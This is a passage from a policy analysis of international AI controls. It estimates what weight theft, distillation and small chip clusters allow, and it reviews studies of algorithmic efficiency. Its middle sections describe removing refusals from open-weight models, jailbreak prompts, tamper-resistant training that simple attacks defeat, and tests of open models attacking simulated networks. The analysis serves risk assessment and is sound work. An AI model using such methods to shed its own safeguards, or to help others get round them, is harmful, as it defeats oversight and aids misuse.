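A finished model's performance does not show how much distillation contributed to it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models when it came out in 2026, but Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody outside the company knows how much of its ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. An assessor would learn more by testing whether a distilled model has the capability that the controls are supposed to contain, such as finding software flaws. If it lacks that capability, the leak does not matter for this purpose, even if the model does other tasks well.

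Distillation needs little computation. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training a model that uses 100 billion weights per token on ten billion tokens of collected answers would take about 6×10^21 FLOP. That is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft agreement of November 2025 would start to require reports, and far below its limit for retraining older models. But the developer has to start from a model that is already good. A developer who doesn't have one must either download one or train one, and training one takes a large run that chip controls might prevent.

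Model providers can make distillation harder. The agencies recommend that they check identities more strictly, watch for accounts that run day and night without a break, and subtly change their answers to suspected operators so that the answers are less useful for training. These measures cover only a provider's own customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that it remains hard to stop operators from buying conversations from third parties. Researchers at the firm Xint also found a flaw in OpenAI's software that let them move a model's reasoning traces, the working it produces before an answer, from one model to another. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that this could have made distillation cheaper.

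Identity checks also fail when a criminal takes over a real customer's account. Greig reports that Google's investigators found several groups doing this in 2026, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. A provider can close a hijacked account to stop further use of the model, but it cannot get back answers that somebody has already saved.

### When the developer publishes the weights

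Many developers simply put their weights online for anyone to download. Security then has no further purpose for that model.

Open-weight models have generally been somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. Transformer reports that DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, said on releasing its V4 model in 2026 that it was three to six months behind the leading models. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and a single figure for general performance can hide large differences between fields. A model might be three months behind in mathematics and a year behind in breaking into networks. A regime meant to prevent cyberattacks should be based on the gap in hacking ability.

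Even so, the estimate suggests that a leading company could achieve little through its own security. If it protected its weights perfectly and open-weight developers stayed six months behind it in every field, each new capability would reach the public six months later. The company's security could not lengthen that delay, because the open-weight developers are training their own models.

A treaty that banned large training runs could lengthen it, since the ban would apply to open-weight developers too. The ban would not affect models they had already released. Each release before the treaty took effect would therefore permanently raise the capability available to anyone with a few suitable chips, and a developer that expected a ban would have a reason to publish early.

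Barnett is slightly more hopeful when a model has reached only a limited group. The authorities might then find the holders and stop the file from spreading further, although they would find it very hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded the model, there is no realistic way to recall it.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Two governments might agree that a model is too dangerous to exist and order its developer to delete it. Even if the developer deleted every copy, it might be unable to convince the other government that it had done so. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

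Model weights are hard to recall partly because training itself produces copies. In a large run, developers divide the work among many groups of chips and typically load a copy of the weights onto each group. They also save versions of the model, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals so that a hardware failure doesn't erase weeks of progress. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model. Researchers, engineers and the servers that run the model for customers may all need further copies. By the time anyone decides that the model is dangerous, it may already exist in hundreds of places.

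The copies are also small. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes), which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Sixteen H100s, by comparison, fill two heavy servers and need a substantial power supply.

Inspectors have a factory count for chips, but no such total exists for copies of a file. If they watch a developer destroy a thousand drives, they know those drives are gone but learn nothing about a drive that somebody took home the month before. Searching harder helps only if they have some idea where to look.

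A developer could try to solve this by keeping every copy of the weights under supervision from the first day of training. Inspectors would have to control every drive and cable, and tamper-proof logs would have to record each copy. That would be a large improvement, but Barnett doubts that it would be enough. Working chips give off physical signals, such as changes in their power use, from which an expert may be able to reconstruct the weights. This would be much easier for the developer, who owns the hardware, than for an outside spy. Supervision could also only help with future models.

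Barnett concludes that a successful regime most likely has to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, including models that could speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor. If someone trains one anyway, he thinks governments should at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for signs that the weights have escaped. A public release would force governments to track even the small clusters that the draft agreement leaves alone.

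This may undervalue imperfect deletion. Nobody can steal a copy that has been destroyed, and a government that secretly kept the file could not use it widely without chips and staff, either of which might expose the secret. Deletion combined with a tight limit on chips could therefore do much to prevent harms that need thousands of copies running at once. It would offer little protection against harms that need only one copy, and it would not reassure a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage from a single hidden drive.

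### Which protections would survive stronger attackers

If nobody can recall a model, a regime has to keep the weights from leaving. Much of RAND's approach relies on layers. Suppose an intruder has an even chance of getting through each of the eight layers at SL5. If the layers are independent, only 1 attempt in 256 gets through all of them. But if most of the layers are software and the attacker has a general ability to break software, the layers will tend to fail together. Eight layers might then protect the weights little better than one, and the regime would depend on any physical barriers among them.

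Limiting uploads is a simple way to slow the theft of a model's weights, because a server that answers questions needs to send out only a modest amount of data. If the limit makes copying the whole model take 300 days, and the operator has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day, the chance of catching the thief before the copy is complete is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Brown and colleagues estimate that compressing the weights can shorten a theft from months to days, although they tested how well compressed models perform only on small models. If copying took ten days, the chance of catching the thief would fall to about 10 per cent.

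RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Their effectiveness depends largely on how the operator enforces them. A software setting is worthless against an intruder who controls the software. At SL4, RAND asks for hardware that restricts the output rate, and the most robust version would be a connection that physically cannot carry more data. That limit would still hold if an intruder took over the whole server, but it would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a drive, or prevent distillation, which uses the answers the server is supposed to send.

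Developers can also watermark a model to help trace leaks. They make tiny changes to the weights that encode when and where a particular copy was made, then read the code from a stolen file. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and the full message survived a modest amount of further training, but they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. Even a permanent watermark identifies the source of a leak only after investigators have obtained the stolen file, and a state that runs the model in secret will not show it to them. Attackers who can read all the developer's files may also find the key to the mark. Watermarks could help to punish careless companies and trace criminals, but a breach-resistant regime should not rely on them.

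An isolated facility is the protection most likely to last. At SL5, RAND would keep all weights, except those in use for customers, on a network with no outside connection. Guards would supervise everyone who entered, and strict rules would stop even authorised staff from taking out large amounts of data. An attacker would then need a person or a device inside the building. RAND lists ways attackers have reached disconnected networks, including through equipment that was compromised before it arrived. But inspectors can search bags, check deliveries and watch doors.

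The exception for customers is the weak point, because a company that sells access to its model over the internet has to keep working copies on machines that can be reached from the internet, at least indirectly. RAND says that serving customers at SL5 will need further research, and it recommends developing sealed devices that would hold the weights and have a very narrow interface. Until such devices exist, a developer can properly isolate only the models it is not selling.

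## Estimating what a few chips can do with a copied model

Once someone outside the developer's control has a model's weights, limits on chips matter only if they keep that person from running or changing the model. An assessor can use a few published numbers to estimate whether they do. This section considers Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025, running on the 16 H100s that the draft agreement of November 2025 would leave unmonitored.

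### Whether the model fits

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the AI chips. The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the bits that store each one. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, a common format, they take up 2,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of this memory, so the model would need at least 25 H100s, which is more than the draft allows.

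Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called *quantisation*, shrinks the model, often with little loss of quality. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight instead of 16 and still reproduced the developer's own scores on two tests (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, K2 takes up 500 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB, so half of the unmonitored cluster could hold the model, with 140 GB left for the text it is working on. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model, by contrast, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

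Larger models may not fit on 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists K2's July 2026 successor as having 2.8 trillion weights stored at 4 bits, which comes to about 1,400 GB. NVIDIA tested K3 on eight of its newer GB300 chips, each with more than three times the memory of an H100. Eight of them would exceed the draft's limit, which applies to memory as well as speed. Somebody with only 16 H100s could compress K3 further or keep part of it in slower memory, but would lose quality or speed. The memory limit therefore gives some protection against running the largest models, though it will give less if developers put the same abilities into smaller ones.

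### How much retraining the cluster could do

Memory depends on all of a model's weights, but computation depends only on those it uses. K2 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, meaning that its network has many separate parts and each token passes through only a few of them. It uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token. The earlier rule of six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it, therefore counts only these active weights:

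training compute = 6 × active weights × tokens.

K2's original training used 15.5 trillion tokens, so it took about 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the level at which the draft would ban a run. Fine-tuning the finished model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred long books, would take 6 × 32 billion × 100 million, or about 2×10^19 FLOP. That is about 1/50,000 of the ban level. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed would finish in under two hours.

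The table gives the same calculation for larger amounts of text, with the whole unmonitored cluster running at 40 per cent.

| Tokens | Compute | Time on 16 H100s | Rule in the draft for a model that predates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.9×10^19 FLOP | 51 minutes | None |
| 10 billion | 1.9×10^21 FLOP | 3.5 days | None |
| 100 billion | 1.9×10^22 FLOP | 5 weeks | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
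| 1 trillion | 1.9×10^23 FLOP | Nearly a year | Prohibited |

Forty per cent may be optimistic for such a large model on so few chips. But even at 4 per cent, the 100-million-token run would take less than a day on eight chips, so estimates for light retraining do not need an accurate percentage. The number of tokens matters more. It is easy to underestimate for reinforcement learning, because the model makes many attempts at each task and the assessor has to count every token it produces, including those in failed attempts.

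Memory limits retraining more than computation does. In ordinary training, a computer stores each weight at high precision, along with the proposed adjustment to it and a running record of earlier adjustments. This typically takes 16 bytes per weight, or 16,000 GB for K2, which is the memory of 200 H100s.

*Adapter* methods avoid most of this. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones that change what the model does. Frozen weights need no adjustments or records and can stay at 4 bits. If the adapter has a billion weights, a thousandth of the model's total, it needs about 16 GB on top of the 500 GB for K2. Eight H100s could hold both, with some room for intermediate results. Adapters work well for changing how a model behaves but have less capacity for large amounts of new knowledge. The last rows of the table may therefore overstate what someone with 16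 chips would gain from months of retraining.

### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

A model can fail to help with a dangerous task because its developer trained it to refuse or because it cannot do the task. A chatbot that declines to explain a laboratory procedure may still be able to explain it. Removing the refusal gives the user access to whatever the model could already do. If the model lacks the ability, training it to do the task takes suitable data and usually much more computation than removing a refusal.

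CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes *abliteration*, the removal of a model's ability to refuse requests. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. A user who downloads one doesn't need to know how to train models and needs only enough chips to run it.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tested how much more dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning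 methods and did not release the retrained models.

After its refusals were removed, the model refused almost none of the unsafe requests and kept its score on a general test of scientific knowledge.

The gains in biology came partly from this change and partly from new ability. One test consisted of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which experts score about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one scored higher than the experts. But the retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had prepared training data specifically for that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model released four months earlier, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. The two scored about the same on tests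 run with the non-profit SecureBio.

Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, both the original and retrained versions failed every time unless they received hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too early on promising approaches, which its training before release had already targeted. Repeated attempts would have been a slow remedy, since Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving three quarters of the puzzles would take 367 tries per puzzle.

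A model reaches "High", OpenAI's own threshold for concern in biology, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach that threshold or the equivalent one for hacking.

The company had an interest in this answer because it was deciding whether to release its own product. The tests also only approximated real attacks, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better tools or more data might have produced a more capable model. They compared it with rival open models that they had not retrained, which understates how dangerous those rivals could become. Still, a model's developer probably knows better than anyone how to improve it, so it is informative that the developer's own methods improved the model's hacking so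 little.

If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, a $1 million budget buys 400,000 chip-hours, which the unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would need almost three years to provide. At 40 per cent of maximum speed, those hours yield about 6×10^23 FLOP, well over the draft's limit for retraining older models. The 100-million-token run on K2 costs about $34 at the same rental price. A 16-chip limit could seriously slow an attacker who wants to add a difficult ability, but it would do almost nothing to hinder one who only wants the model to stop refusing.

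### Newer models and what they already do

Open-weight models have become more capable since 2025, so an attacker may no longer need to add anything. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

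GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how a request was worded. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a publicly known prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on known software flaws. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often than American ones.

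CAISI used only prompts and did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it calls its results a lower bound on misuse. It notes that anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can circumvent the safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. A low refusal rate is a bad sign for an open-weight model, but a high one is only slightly reassuring. An assessor should ask what the model can do without its refusals.

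For hacking, there is a partial answer for a more recent model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI together tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. They gave it a simulated company network of about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

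| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. A real network would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a separate test of 41 tasks, K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

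These results make OpenAI's experiment less reassuring. Within a year, open-weight models went from failing every step-by-step network attack in OpenAI's tests to occasionally completing a long one, though the comparison is rough because the networks differed. The improvement came from better general training by the developers, at a scale that chip controls might have prevented. But nobody needs to repeat that training, because the weights are already available.

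### Safeguards that are meant to survive retraining

If ordinary refusals are easy to remove, a developer could try to build in more durable safeguards before publishing the weights. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to unlock. Another is *tamper-resistant training*, in which the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights until those attempts fail.

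OpenAI tried the first approach with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological content and roughly halving several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then removed the refusals from gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini and compared the two. o4-mini did about equally well on general tests, but its biology data had not been halved. The researchers expected gpt-oss to do worse than o4-mini in biology, but it did not.

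The filtering seems to have achieved little, as far as these tests can measure. But if removing that much biology text did not lower the score, an attacker who put it back might not raise the score much either. Wallace and colleagues make this point cautiously, and they think restoring the documents they had removed for safety might still help an attacker.

Stricter filtering may work better. Wallace and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which claims in its subtitle that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. But even a thoroughly filtered model can take in the missing information from other sources. In OpenAI's experiment, access to a web browser was one of the main sources of improvement in biology, so filtering protects best when the missing knowledge is also hard to find elsewhere. Filtering is also poorly suited to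 preventing hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same skills as repairing it.

Tamper-resistant training has a different weakness, because an attacker can use attacks the developer did not simulate. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches the discouraging conclusion stated in its title. According to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers in this field choose different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, which makes their claims hard to compare. The paper offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, using nine kinds of tampering. A regime should not rely on a defence until people other than its inventors have tested it.

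Defenders of these methods can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. If it made retraining take a hundred times as many tokens, the 100-million-token run on K2 would grow to 10 billion tokens, and its cost would rise from $34 to about $3,400. That would deter some hobbyists, and the need for more data and skill might deter more. But the run would still take only three and a half days on the unmonitored cluster and stay below the draft's reporting threshold. To reach that threshold, the safeguard would have to multiply the computation by more than 500.

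The reply also overlooks that one person who defeats the safeguard can publish the altered weights, so other attackers don't have to pay. Raising the cost of defeating the safeguard helps most when the few who can afford it, such as intelligence agencies, don't want to share the result, and least with a popular open-weight model, which thousands of people may be trying to alter.

### How many copies the cluster could run

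Retraining happens once, but the holder of a model also needs chips for as long as he uses it, and here a limit on chips has more effect. A computer does not need a separate set of weights for every user. It loads them once and works on many conversations at the same time, so a "copy" here means one conversation or one agent working on its own task. Each copy needs memory for a record of the text it has read and written so far. This gives a simple estimate:

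copies at once = (total memory − memory for the weights) ÷ memory per copy.

If each agent needs 5 GB of memory, the 16 H100s can run (1,280 − 500) ÷ 5, or about 156 copies of K2. Short conversations might need 2 GB each, which allows 390 copies, and very long tasks might need 20 GB, which allows 39. The 5 GB figure is an assumption, and the assessor should replace it with a measurement for the model being assessed.

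The copies' speed is also limited, because the chips have to read the weights and the agents' records for every new token. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full memory once, so no agent can produce more than about 40 tokens a second when the memory is full. At a more realistic 20 tokens a second, 156 agents produce about 270 million tokens a day, using little more than 1 per cent of the cluster's maximum computing speed. The draft's separate limit on memory therefore restricts the number of copies more than a limit on operations per second, which would be a poor way to do so on its own.

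A disinformation campaign that needs 10,000 copies of the model running for a week would take more than a year on this cluster. The attacker might speed it up by using a smaller model that writes well enough, but the cluster would still do far less than a large data centre could.

An intrusion needs fewer copies. Each attempt in the AISI and CAISI network test could use up to 100 million tokens. If a later model had K3's skill and K2's size, the cluster could make between two and three attempts a day, even if the model had to generate every token. At K3's success rate of one in ten, it would complete the simulated attack about every four days. That is enough to seriously damage poorly defended organisations one at a time, but far too slow to attack thousands at once.

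The cap also depends on the attacker obeying the limit or being unable to get more chips. Running 700 copies of K2 at once, about the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, would take 4,000 GB, or 50 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect a cluster of fewer than 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find, and this one would be half that size. For a criminal group willing to break the rules, the practical cap may therefore be several hundred copies.

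For some purposes, 156 copies is already a lot. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress in training methods through inference alone, without another large training run. A group of 156 copies running around the clock would be larger than many academic laboratories. But the copies would have to test their ideas on the same 16 chips they were running on, which would be a serious handicap. How much this would slow the work depends on how much AI research relies on large experiments, which nobody has settled.

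### How soon one consumer chip catches up

All these estimates assume data-centre chips. If a comparable model runs on the graphics card in a gaming computer, a limit of 16 H100s has no effect on who can use it.

Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open ones small enough to run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming chip that cost under $2,500, and found that the open models could match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, an open model of about 30 billion weights from the Chinese developer Qwen scored 53 on a widely used index of general ability. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 nearly eight months before. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the gap in practical use may be somewhat longer.

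Those data end in August 2025. The newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, most of which need far more than one gaming chip. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index. The gap in hacking has also narrowed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. He adds that the gap is a little longer on extended attacks against simulated networks.

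A leading open model still has to shrink a great deal to fit on a gaming chip. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, which holds at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits each. K3 has more than 40 times as many. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), an engineer who works on local AI, forecasts that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to a closed model from December 2025, so models that run on one gaming chip would be about two years behind closed models.

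This is one person's forecast, and it implies a much longer lag than Epoch AI measured in 2025. This may be partly because leading models have grown and partly because long tasks need more memory than the short questions in older tests. For a model released in late 2026, an assessor could reasonably use a range from six months for answering questions to two years for long independent work such as hacking.

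Chip controls could lengthen that range, because even a small model can take a lot of computation to train. A model that uses all of its 32 billion weights for every token, trained on as much text as K2, takes the same 3×10^24 FLOP as K2. Under an effective ban at 10^24 FLOP, developers could still compress existing models, but nobody could lawfully train a new one like this until better methods cut the computation to a third.

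## Estimating how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Better methods might cut the computation to a third within three months or only after a year and a half, depending on whose estimate is right. The quantity in dispute is *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C ÷ g^t after t years, and its halving time in months is

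12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g.

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it halves every 7.6 months. If it falls by a factor of 10, it halves every 3.6 months. The name is slightly misleading because most published estimates also include gains from better training data.

### Two ways to measure it

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a level of capability, such as a benchmark score, and lists the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The researcher then plots training compute against release date for these models and fits a line, whose slope gives the annual rate. If the least compute used to reach that level was 10^24 FLOP one January and 10^23 FLOP the next, the rate is a factor of 10 per year.

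Usually only a handful of models set such a record at each level, so a single unusual model can change the slope greatly. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth as much training compute. Epoch AI points out that a line through these two models implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year, but Grok 4 more likely used more compute than it needed.

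The alternative is a statistical model of compute, capability and time, fitted to all the available models and not only the record-holders. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a known formula for a language model's error L when it predicts the next token:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, including E, the error that would remain however large N and D became. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make each weight and each token count for more every year, so a newer model behaves like an older one with a larger N and D. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If the values of a weight and a token each doubled every 17 months, the compute needed for a given error would halve every 8.5 months.

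This method uses more data, but its estimate depends on the assumptions. Ho and colleagues chose a version that assumes all developers are equally skilled at any given date and methods improve equally at every scale. They tried about 90 versions and found that some with different assumptions about scale predicted the data nearly as well.

Two studies of image recognition show how much the estimate can depend on the method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. A later statistical study of the same field, whose approach Ho and colleagues adopted, estimated a halving time of nine months, the rate used in the Capability X example.

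### What the main studies found

Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given capability halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of 2.7 times a year, which other writers usually round to 3. The study covers only *pre-training*, the initial training on a large body of text, so it misses the later training that has driven much of the recent progress. Parker Whitfill has argued that the study's assumption of equal skill could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. The figure is still influential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year and cites a single study from 2024.

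Newer models suggest a faster decline. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took a series of capability levels and fitted a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with the least compute. At the median level, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, halving about every three months. An average with weights he chose himself gave 60-fold, or a halving about every two months. The results varied wildly, and Epoch AI notes that one level implied a 30,000-fold fall a year. Scher forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

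He was measuring *catch-up*, or how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Developers trying to build a model better than any existing one may gain less from new methods, because they have no stronger model to learn from.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used nearly the same method and found that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because there was so little data. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, has since raised his own estimate to a factor of about 10 a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He published the estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter and joked about how rough it was. As one check, he compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute but does much better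 on a general knowledge test. That comparison suggests a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which supports the lower part of his interval better than the middle.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the progress that all developers share from each developer's own advantage. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or by a factor of roughly 3.4 a year.

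The smallest amount of compute that any developer needed fell much faster than that. For a low score of 15 per cent, it fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. If those falls took the whole 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, they amount to factors of about 6 and 60 a year. The same dataset can therefore support an annual rate of 3, 6 or 60, depending on whether the question is about developers in general, the most efficient large company or the most efficient model from any developer.

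In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods instead of relying on past results. They compared the compute each method needed and extrapolated to the training compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3×10^22 FLOP. They estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 per year. (An earlier version of the paper estimated 2.2 per year at 10^23 FLOP.) They did not test changes in training data or anything developed after 2023.

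| Estimate | Evidence | Fall per year | Halving time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | 11 months | Very small models; no data experiments |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–5.3) | 8.4 months (14–5) | Old data; pre-training only |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | 3.4 | 7 months | Counts only progress that all developers share |
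| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Lines through similar models | 10 (2–400) | 3.6 months (12–1.4) | Few models at each level |
| Anson Ho at Epoch AI | Judgement from earlier studies | 10 (2–50) | 3.6 months (12–2.1) | Personal estimate |
| Scher at MIRI, measured | Cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 3–2 months | A few models set each line |
| Scher at MIRI, forecast | The same, plus earlier studies | 20 (2–200) | 2.8 months (12–1.6) | Very wide interval |

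The estimates near 3 agree less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known ones, with halving times of six to eight months, describe different things. Two are about training, and the third is about the cost of running a model, a decline the essay attributes mostly to distillation.

### Why the estimates differ so much

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training methods became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient between the two models, even though the models have fairly similar designs. Anson Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could produce such a gain and thinks better data explain much of it.

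Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the fullest case that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained mostly on web pages with little quality control. The training data for Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, also included vast amounts of computer-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would easily beat Qwen3 on material that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

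In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tried to separate progress in model design from progress in data. They updated the model from GPT-2's design to the more recent OLMo-2, and the data from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to a much larger and better filtered one from 2025. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, though they call it naive to conclude that model design work mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues are more doubtful about data, citing a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

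Distillation also makes training appear to need less compute than it does, because researchers usually count only the compute for the small model and not for the large one that taught it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A violator with access to the teacher does get this saving, as in the campaigns against American companies. But distillation does not let a developer go beyond the best teacher available, so if a ban stopped anyone from building stronger models, violators could use distillation to reach the present level of capability but not to exceed it.

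An assessor therefore needs two rates. The fast catch-up estimates apply to a capability that some accessible model already has, because a violator can use every shortcut. The slower estimates are a better guide for a capability that no model has yet.

Benchmarks add another error because developers train models to do well on popular tests. The compute needed to reach a given test score can therefore fall faster than the compute needed for useful ability. Anson Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism, since models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks. The error may be larger for skills that developers don't train for. A rate based on tests of school mathematics, for example, is poor evidence of how fast the compute needed to plan a laboratory experiment falls.

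The explanation that matters most to a regime on chips is that some methods help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. For an easy level of accuracy, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer, and for a harder level it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage kept growing with scale, and they estimate that it had reached a factor of 352 by 2023. *Chinchilla scaling*, a correction to the balance between model size and training data, contributed another factor of 3.7. All the other changes they counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 per cent of the total gain.

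If this is right, new methods brought much smaller gains to anyone training small models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gain at 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20-fold over the whole period, or about 1.3 times a year. This protects a regime less than it first appears to, because the draft agreement of November 2025 would leave runs of up to 10^22 FLOP unmonitored, and Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 2.1 times a year at close to that scale. A week's training on a small cluster would already use enough compute to benefit from nearly all the gains in their reconstruction.

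Their result also needs confirming, because the largest model they trained had only 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern model, and they extrapolated across several powers of ten. Anson Ho adds that models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

### Whether limits on chips would slow the decline

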